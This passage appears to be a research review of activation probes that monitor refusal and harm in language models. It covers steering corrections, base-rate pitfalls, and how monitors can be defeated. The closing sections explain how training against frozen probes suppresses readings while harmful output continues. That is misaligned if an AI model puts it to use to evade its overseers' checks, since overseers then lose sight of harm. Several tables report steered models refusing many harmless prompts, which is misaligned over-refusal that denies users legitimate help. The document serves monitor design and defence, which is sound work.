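No published study seems to have compared the slope or fall of a refusal signal with its level in generated responses. Park and colleagues' results for the first token and for whole answers are both based on the signal's level.

The closest comparison uses a different signal. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain about the next token, at each token of a prompt. They compared the average entropy with several measures of its trend. One was Kendall's τ:

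$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A pair is any two positions in the series. The readings 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 form 15 pairs, and the later reading is lower in every pair, so τ is −1. The readings 3.00, 2.99 and 2.98 also give −1, because τ measures how consistently a series falls rather than how far. Another measure was the share of steps from one token to the next that moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

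The table gives AUCs for separating AdvBench requests from ordinary UltraChat prompts.

| Summary of the entropy series | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Share of steps in the typical direction | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

The trend measures usually predicted harmful output better than the average did, although the average beat τ on Qwen. But the trend was typically downwards in Llama and Qwen and upwards in Gemma, so a designer would have to find its direction separately for each model.

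When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the AUC for the share of steps fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44, all below chance. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. A slope can therefore separate two datasets very well for reasons unrelated to safety.

How well a slope detects jailbreaks also depends on which signal it comes from. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested slopes as jailbreak detectors in Dream, a diffusion language model. One signal's slope had AUCs from 0.40 to 0.83, depending on the attack and the part of the denoising process, while another's had AUCs from 0.86 to 0.98. This is evidence that some slopes are useful for detecting jailbreaks, at least in a diffusion model.

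### Four explanations for a decline

Even a real decline can have several causes, and only some of them are worrying.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Something is suppressing refusal | Continuations sampled after the fall comply more often than those sampled before it, and restoring the signal brings refusals back |
| The model has already refused | The text contains a refusal, and sampled continuations remain safe |
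| Other content dilutes the signal | The projection stays the same while the rest of the activation grows, or the reading recovers at the next formatting token |
| The probe is out of its range | A new probe trained at that position works as well as the old one did earlier |

Sampling continuations is the most direct test because it shows what the model would do next. It takes too much compute to run at every token, but researchers could use it on a few hundred declines in the signal to learn what usually causes them. Reading an inserted header takes less compute but can't show what the model would do next.

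Dilution is easiest to see with cosine readings, which divide the projection by the activation's length. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.82. Adding (4, −3), which is at right angles to that direction, gives (7, −2). The cosine falls by more than half, to 0.36, although the projection is still 2.6 and no refusal has been removed.

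Weng and colleagues found that harm was easy to read at the start of their reasoning models' traces, harder in the middle and easy again where the answer began. One reason they propose is dilution. The tokens in the middle also have to carry a lot of other information about the task, which could weaken the harm signal without erasing it.

A probe can become unreliable when it reads a position or subject unlike those it was trained on. Hazimeh and colleagues trained probes at different denoising steps of a diffusion model and found that a probe could work well at its own step but much worse at another. ForeSight also did worse on unfamiliar subject matter. When Wang and colleagues trained it on HarmEval with Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 averaged 59 on four other datasets, compared with 72 when they trained it on each of those datasets. A long answer that changes the subject could lower a probe's reading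 for the same reason.

### Whether format alone can lower the signal

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked each of a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two forms, open-ended and multiple-choice. The multiple-choice form required the model to answer with a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time, but it almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

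The refusal reading also fell in the multiple-choice form. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the sample of refused questions was also small.

The researchers added the instructions piece by piece to find out which part of the format was responsible. Telling Llama that this was a multiple-choice question often left the probability that it would open with a refusal near the original 0.5. Telling it to answer with only a letter cut that probability to about 0.05.

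Some of that drop is unavoidable because the researchers measured refusal as the probability that the answer would start with "I", and a model that follows the instruction has to start with A, B, C or D. The cosine is better evidence, but they compared cosines only between the complete formats, so the listed options may also have contributed. A cosine can also fall through dilution.

An experiment on attention heads suggests that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to those letters, the probability that it would begin with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The probability remained low, however, and refusal did not return in the same way in Qwen.

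Format alone can lower the signal, at least in Llama. The low reading correctly reflected that the model was less likely to refuse, but the output was a single letter, which is far less useful to an attacker than a set of instructions. The researchers compared the signal at the end of different prompts, so nobody knows whether switching from prose to a table or code in the middle of an answer has a similar effect.

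### Reading harm and refusal together

A refusal reading is much easier to interpret alongside a harm reading.

| | Refusal signal high | Refusal signal low |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal high | Usually a refusal, either of a harmful request or of a harmless one that looks harmful | The most alarming combination: the model represents harm but may not refuse |
| Harm signal low | Possibly a refusal for another reason, such as missing information | Usually an ordinary harmless request, but sometimes a disguised attack |

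A decline is worrying when the refusal signal falls while the harm signal stays high. If both fall, the conversation may have moved to a safer subject. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the harm signal fell in reasoning traces that led to safe answers.

Weng and colleagues' measurements broadly fit the table. They combined the harm signals read from attention layers into one score and the refusal signals written by MLPs into another. Plain harmful requests scored high on both, and ordinary harmless requests scored low. ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests in code, tables or stories, had the lowest harm scores and fairly low refusal scores, and succeeded most often. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused scored higher on both than those they answered.

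They also used the scores to decide which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt. The average of three error rates was 38.1% with the harm score alone, 35.0% with the refusal score alone and 30.3% with both. This suggests that the two signals carry different information, although the test set was designed to include many prompts that the models had previously handled badly.

An attack's position in the table can depend on how harm and refusal are measured. Weng and colleagues found stronger signs of harm for PAIR than for ReNeLLM, but weak refusal writing. Chua and colleagues found low harm and high refusal for PAIR in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and methods, so neither result is enough to determine where PAIR belongs.

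The table is also less reliable once an answer has begun, because the harmful answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both signals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two response directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so a harm signal can raise the refusal reading by itself. During an answer, a high harm reading deserves a second check regardless of the refusal reading, unless the text is plainly a refusal.

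### Base rates and AUC

Even a monitor with good detection will mostly raise false alarms if harmful responses are rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 80% of harmful responses while flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million responses:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
- Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are right, or 0.8%.

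If the false positive rate falls to 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms, and 14% of alarms are right. In general, with a harmful share $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 harmless responses.

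A decline that is only somewhat more common in harmful responses would therefore be almost useless on its own. If it occurred in 60% of harmful responses and 20% of harmless ones, seeing it would raise the chance that a response is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to only about 3 in 10,000.

A monitor could be more useful as a second check on suspicious requests. If an earlier check selected a group in which 1 response in 100 was harmful, a monitor with 80% detection and 1% false positives would flag responses of which about 45% were harmful. This assumes that the monitor is as accurate within that group as it is overall, which is optimistic because the harmless requests in the group would be the ones that look most harmful.

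AUC can hide this problem. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, from 0% to 100%, so the part below a 1% false positive rate can contribute at most 0.01. A monitor that detected nothing in that range and everything above it would still have an AUC of 0.99.

Llorente-Saguer found a less extreme case in ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. Its AUC on harmful prompts was 0.939, but it detected only 30.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were harmful, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

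A fixed threshold can also become less effective while the AUC stays stable. When *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* varied the length of the generated answer, the detector still ranked attacks relative to harmless cases about as well, but it caught a smaller share of attacks at a fixed threshold.

### What an adequate test would need

A proper test would use complete responses from the same model, including harmful answers, refusals with different wording, harmless answers to alarming questions, and many long harmless answers in different formats. People would mark the first harmful token in each harmful answer, and the monitor would have to predict the harm before that token.

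The researchers would then compare three predictors at the same token: the signal's current level, its fall, and both together. Each should also include the signal's reading at the end of the prompt. If adding the fall doesn't improve detection, it only repeats information from the prompt or the current level.

Tests of whether a weakening signal predicts harmful output need to account for response length. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers at different computational depths and cuts all the answers to a given prompt to the same length. It also runs the same measurements on harmless prompts, which helps separate a general change in refusal from one specific to harm. A test of a weakening signal could similarly match harmful and harmless responses by length and, like *TRACE*, report false positives separately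 for short and long responses.

*ROM* (2026) offers other useful controls, although it studies when reasoning models begin to overthink rather than when they become harmful. It trains a classifier on only token position and response length to measure how much those alone can predict. It also assigns each response the transition point from a different response. If an apparent warning before the first harmful token were just as strong before a borrowed point, it would reflect position in the response rather than approaching harm. *ROM* also keeps whole responses out of training, so a probe can't score well by recognising a response it has already seen part of.

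The set of harmless responses also has to be large to measure a low false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation had 750 harmless prompts, so a rate of 1% means seven or eight false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, it would take about 20,000 harmless responses to get even ten.

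## Correcting the model when the signal weakens

When the refusal signal weakens, a monitor can change the model's activations and let the model continue, instead of stopping the answer. This is called steering. It could make false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless answer may still be usable after a small correction, whereas stopping would cut it off. How well steering works depends on how much the correction damages answers that were already fine.

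### Adding a direction or limiting a projection

For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, most corrections take one of these forms:

- Addition: $h' = h + \alpha v$, with the same strength $\alpha$ at every token.
- Conditional addition: $h' = h + \alpha v$ if a test $c(h)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and $h' = h$ otherwise.
- A floor: $h' = h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\; 0)\,v$, which raises the projection to $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing.

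A ceiling works the same way in reverse, and using both keeps the projection within a range.

The table compares addition with a floor for the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength and the floor are both 2.

| | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1), reading 2.6 | (1, −1), reading −0.2 |
| After addition | (4.2, 2.6), reading 4.6 | (2.2, 0.6), reading 1.8 |
| After applying the floor | (3, 1), reading 2.6 | (2.32, 0.76), reading 2.0 |

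Addition raises the strong signal far above its original level but still leaves the weak one below 2. The floor raises only the weak signal, by exactly the amount it falls short.

However, a floor only suits a signal that is normally high. Refusal readings are normally low on harmless requests, so a floor of 2 would raise the reading even for a question about bread recipes. Raising it could make the model refuse to answer, as adding a refusal direction did in Arditi and colleagues' tests. A floor on refusal should therefore apply only under a further condition, such as a high harm reading.

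### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one direction to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. Their method, CAST, computes

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ along a condition direction $c$, and sim is the cosine between that part and the whole activation. The function $f$ is 1 if the cosine is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once the condition holds, the program adds the refusal direction at every later step.

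The condition direction came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, and 4,050 Alpaca instructions. An automatic search picked the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counted as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, the condition held when the cosine at layer 7 was below 0.048.

The researchers tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates before and after.

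| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The harmless prompts were easy cases, since they came from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the condition. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used much harder ones. For each model, they collected 50 jailbreak prompts that had produced harmful answers, then had a language model write variations on each. Some variations kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, spelling or language. Others were harmless but kept the original's structure or its most alarming words.

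They compared CAST with plain addition, AdaSteer and *AlphaSteer* (2025). AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using directions for harm and refusal, while AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to have almost no effect on harmless activations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts refused | Change on MMLU (points) |
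|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 2.9% | |
| Plain addition | 88.4% | 52.2% | −6.2 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 29.2% | −0.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 26.2% | −2.5 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | −5.8 |

CAST barely changed MMLU accuracy but made the model refuse ten times as many harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. MMLU questions rarely look like jailbreaks, so they seldom trigger CAST's steering. Results also varied by model. Mistral-7B with CAST refused only 8.6% of the harmless prompts. Gemma 3 4B with AlphaSteer refused only 5.2%, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 10.2 points.

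These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where such prompts are uncommon. They matter more when a monitor triggers the correction, because the monitor's false alarms are likely to come from such prompts.

Steering can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and scored the answers on 67. On average, a direction significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours. Much of this followed one pattern, with answers becoming either longer and more explanatory or shorter.

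A common safety check measures the cosine between a new steering direction and the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that this cosine had no positive correlation with the steering's effect on refusal. A better method used unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer affects later layers. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

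### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set a floor on a normally high signal that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual persona as a helpful assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find the direction, they had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Another language model judged whether the answers really played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers that did, which gave a vector $\mu_r$ for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to get $\mu_{\text{default}}$. With $N$ role vectors, the axis is

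$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} \mu_r$$

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without treating the ordinary answers differently. Consultants and reviewers were at one end of this direction, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Its cosine with the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and steered it away from the Assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

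The researchers had other language models play users for up to 15 turns to see how the reading changes over a conversation. The reading stayed in the normal range when the conversation was about coding or writing. It fell much further when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

The reading depended mostly on the latest message, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The meaning of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reading moved from the previous one. The reading could also recover. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information, then returned to the normal range after several ordinary how-to questions. It had answered the earlier unethical requests every time, but after this return it refused a request about a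 fake passport in half of the samples.

Harmful answers were more likely after a low reading, but did not always follow one. The researchers gave the model a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The correlation between the first turn's reading and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

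Lu and colleagues use the name "activation capping" for their floor. They set it at the 25th percentile of the readings in their collection of role-played and ordinary answers, and applied it at every token. It had to cover several neighbouring layers to be useful (8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama). The 25th percentile was close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so the floor probably changes many activations that haven't drifted.

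Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on the unaltered models, so a cut of that size would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Capping caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Those results come from the best of many combinations of layers and floors, apparently chosen using the same tests, so they may be slightly optimistic. The tests also didn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests or how well it can still play harmless characters, which seems to be the ability most at risk.

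The researchers also replayed some troubling conversations with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. Llama had encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts without capping, but with capping it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. There were only a few of these conversations, and the users weren't real patients or customers, so the replays are more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

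### Adapting the strength to the input

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took refusal directions from text and used them to make models refuse harmful images. Their first formula amplified whatever refusal reading was already there:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the correction doubles the reading. But images of all kinds tended to have high refusal readings, and at one layer of Gemma 3, the correction made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

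Their solution, MARS, first subtracts $\mu$, the average activation for images of random colours, which have no harmful or harmless content. If the remaining activation has a positive refusal reading, MARS adds the refusal direction with strength

$$r = \min\big(\|h - \mu - m_{\text{accept}}\|,\; \|h - \mu - m_{\text{refuse}}\|\big)$$

where $m_{\text{accept}}$ and $m_{\text{refuse}}$ are the centres of the accepted and refused text prompts. The reading determines only whether to steer. The distance to the nearer centre determines how far, which is meant to keep the activation in a region the model knows. MARS steers the prompt and the first generated token, then leaves the rest of the answer alone.

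The table shows how often the models refused to describe 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe images, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
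| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU. D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal, which understates the loss. A low refusal rate on one kind of harmless request doesn't guarantee that a correction is safe for others.

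Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained a small network to choose the strength. It reads the last prompt token's activations in the final third of the layers, then outputs an overall strength $s$ and a weight $w_l$ between 0 and 1 for each layer. The correction at layer $l$ is

$$h_l' = h_l + s\,w_l\,\alpha\,v$$

with $\alpha$ fixed at 2. Training pushed $s$ towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones.

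In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 32.0% to 93.0% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and from 12.2% to 78.9% on jailbreaks. CAST reached 46.0% and 63.9%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, and accuracy on school maths problems from 77.6% to 77.1%. Accuracy fell more in Mistral-7B, by 2.9 points on MMLU and 4.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Hegazy and colleagues did not report a refusal rate for harmless requests. Their closest measure is AlpacaEval, where a judge compared the steered and original models' answers to everyday instructions. The steered model won 49.8% of the time, so it was about as helpful as the original. Doubling $\alpha$ to 4 lowered the win rate to 42.1% and raised the refusal rate on ToxicChat by only about 2 percentage points.

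The large gains call for caution because the steering direction came from the model's output vectors for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and the main test for a refusal was a search for the same phrases, with GPT-4o as a second judge. The account of the layer weights is also doubtful. The training loss contains only $s$, so it can't directly train the network to favour particular layers, and the weights averaged 0.509, close to what an untrained output would give.

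### Steering changes the reading

Once a system steers along a direction, the reading on that direction no longer measures the model's own state. Adding 2 units raises the reading by 2 whatever the model is doing, and setting a floor of 2 keeps the reading from falling below 2. A monitor that reads the activation after the correction will therefore always show a recovery.

The simplest remedy is to read the activation just before the correction. If the system steers at only one layer, this reading is exactly what the unsteered model would produce for the same text, because it depends only on earlier layers. If the correction enforces a floor, its size also shows how far below the floor the signal would otherwise have fallen. If the system steers at several layers, as activation capping does, only the reading at the first of them is unaffected by steering.

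Monitoring a different signal from the one being steered can help, but not if the two overlap. Chua and colleagues found that the response directions for refusal and harm are closely aligned in Qwen2.5-7B, so adding 2 units of refusal would raise the harm reading by about 1.4 even if the text were harmless. A harm reading from an earlier layer would avoid this.

Even a clean reading still depends on the text, which the steered model has helped to write. If the correction makes the model write "I'm sorry", the refusal reading may rise, the system may stop steering, and the signal may fall again. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, analysed this kind of loop. Their system reads each activation before any correction and computes the shortfall $e_t$ from a target level. It then steers that token with probability

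$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar{e}_t$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where $\bar{e}_t$ is a moving average of the shortfall, which gives lasting declines more weight.

To find out when the loop is stable, they assumed that a fraction $\phi$ of each reading carries over to the next token and that steering a token adds $g$ to the next reading. Without the moving average, each token multiplies any deviation from the loop's resting level by $\phi - g\kappa_p$ on average. With $\phi = 0.8$, $g = 0.5$ and $\kappa_p = 1$, the factor is 0.3, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.3 after one token and 0.09 after two. With $\kappa_p = 4$, the factor is −1.2, so each correction overshoots by more than the last until the system alternates between always steering and never steering.

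A stable loop can also settle below its target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that ordinary steering methods have this problem, and in Eshraghi and colleagues' analysis the moving average narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They tested behaviours such as toxicity in base models, so nobody yet knows what values of $\phi$ and $g$ a refusal signal would have. The values may also differ between uses of the same model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat can be badly wrong when the model works as an agent.

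### Judgement or words of refusal?

A corrected model might refuse because it again treats the request as harmful, or only because steering has made words such as "I'm sorry" more likely. In the second case, the model is no better than before at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

Some refusals produced by steering involve no judgement of harm. When Lee and colleagues added their refusal direction regardless of the prompt, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro, on the grounds that the question was related to its capabilities. The direction came from harmless instructions followed by openings such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me", so it had little to do with harm. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' test, adding the refusal direction made a model answer "No" when asked whether a bomb request could cause harm.

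In a broader test on PatchBench, Gemma 3 4B with plain addition refused 87.1% of the harmful prompts but also 71.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble them. If plain addition had restored the model's judgement, the gap between the two rates should have been much larger.

Steering can affect more than the opening phrase, though. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering along the directions for each kind of refusal also changed the reasons models gave. But the models normally accepted these prompts, so this may only show that steering can make a model produce a reason that fits the refusal.

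The evidence is stronger in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* steered R1-8B towards compliance on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 39% when its original reasoning trace was held fixed, and with 94% when it wrote a new trace under steering. It still complied with 48% when steering was turned off but the new traces were kept, so steering had changed the reasoning in a way that outlasted the intervention. But this experiment weakened refusal, and restoring it may work differently. Yong and Bach's result is closer to restoration, because strengthening the harm signal after an excuse in the trace made their model refuse more often.

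Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that a correction can restore more than stock phrases. When they steered models towards the Assistant, most of the improvement came from harmless, relevant answers, and refusals rose only slightly. When asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. *ALTSTEER* combines refusal steering with a second direction for constructive alternatives, to elicit this kind of answer directly.

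*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether a model uses an edited activation. The researchers trained models to track a changing value step by step, then altered the internal representation of one step without changing the text. The next steps followed from the altered value, so the models were computing with it. The researchers warn that some edits change behaviour without the model computing from them in this way. A comparable test for refusal would be to restore the refusal signal halfway through a harmful answer, then check whether the model also changes its answers to new questions about the request's likely consequences.

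## Whether training, models or users can defeat the monitor

A monitor that works well in initial tests can fail later if developers train the model in a way that rewards good readings, if the model alters its own activations, or if users change the input or fine-tune the model. These changes require different kinds of access and interact differently with a persistence rule that raises an alarm only after several high harm readings.

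| Route | Access needed | Effect of a persistence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the probe | The model's weights and the probe's scores | Hurts if training lowers every reading, because no long run is left |
| Self-control by the model | Only the conversation | Mixed: a moving average tolerates a brief dip, but a count of consecutive readings restarts |
| Changing the input | Only the text box | Prevents alarms over single words, but can miss a short harmful passage |
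| Fine-tuning by users | A fine-tuning service | Apparently untested, but a shift in every reading would defeat it |

### Why a reading can change when the behaviour doesn't

Training a model to improve a probe's score can adjust its weights in ways that improve the score without making the model any safer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

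Suppose two harmful answers have harm readings of 4.8 and 5.2, two harmless ones have readings of −0.2 and 0.2, and the alarm threshold is 2.5. Training then shifts every activation 6 units against the probe's direction. The readings become −1.2, −0.8, −6.2 and −5.8, so none of the answers triggers the alarm. The harmful answers still score about 5 units above the harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1. The model can still generate the same text, because training can also adjust the later layers to compensate for the shift.

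Training that lowered every harm reading by the same amount could defeat a persistence rule, but not a rule based on how far the readings rise. If the harm readings in an answer are 0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0, the last four are above a threshold of 1. Subtracting 3 from each leaves none above the threshold, but the rise from lowest to highest is still 2.7. A rule based on the rise would fail only if training also made the rise smaller.

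### Frozen probes and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether developers can make a model safer by training it against harm probes. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests, an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no refusal training to remove. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, then trained each model for 50 steps.

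At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probes scored every token of the answers at layer 19. Training pushed the scores towards harmless, while a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear ones. A non-linear probe passes the activation through a small learned layer before computing the weighted sum, and the set flags a token if any of its probes does.

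The most important difference was between frozen probes and probes that the researchers refitted after every step. With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, so the probes no longer flagged anything, but the answers' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. As in the example above, the readings for harmful and harmless answers had both moved down, until the harmful ones fell below the threshold.

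Refitting the probes made the answers much less harmful. The researchers analysed model versions that kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following. The linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

However, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, so part of the improvement came from the models failing to write anything usable.

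This is a problem for a monitor that relies on a refusal signal. Abliterating the models again, after training with updated probes, changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07. The same edit raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. The safety of the probe-trained models seems to depend very little on a refusal direction, so a weak refusal reading in one of them may mean nothing.

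The 16 non-linear probes reduced harmfulness further than the single linear probe at similar levels of ability. The number of probes doesn't seem to be the reason, since sets of 1 to 64 non-linear probes gave largely overlapping results in Mistral. The linear probe also did about as well in that model.

The researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models to test whether harm was still detectable. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

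| Model trained against | Probes during training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Harm was almost as easy to detect after training as before, even when the frozen probe had stopped working. But the examples came from BeaverTails, so this shows only that the trained models still represent existing harmful text as harmful. A new probe would have to be tested on the trained models' own harmful answers to show that it could catch them. An AUC below 0.9 is also modest for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

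A new probe can also react to words rather than to harm. In one harmless recipe from a trained Llama, the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although its average score over the whole answer counted as harmless.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. They measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.70 with 16 non-linear ones, and the answers stayed coherent. New probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data used to train them. Their AUC on MASK was only 0.69 to 0.72, but it was also low for the original model, at 0.73.

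### Training against toxicity probes

The way a probe enters training may matter as well. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training reply to toxic online comments. Their linear probes read the average activation over each reply, and they used the probes in two ways:

- In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model learned to favour the least toxic one. For comparison, a text classifier did the picking instead.
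- In penalty training, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, and the training loss included a frozen probe's estimate of how toxic the activations were.

The original model's replies were toxic 22% to 23% of the time. Held-out probes are ones that the researchers trained beforehand but did not use when training the model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
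|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty had almost no effect on behaviour. Toxicity fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies across 100 prompts. The AUC of the penalised probes also fell only slightly. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the scores fell while toxic replies still ranked above non-toxic ones, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This fits the failure of the frozen harm probes, whose readings fell for both harmful and harmless answers.

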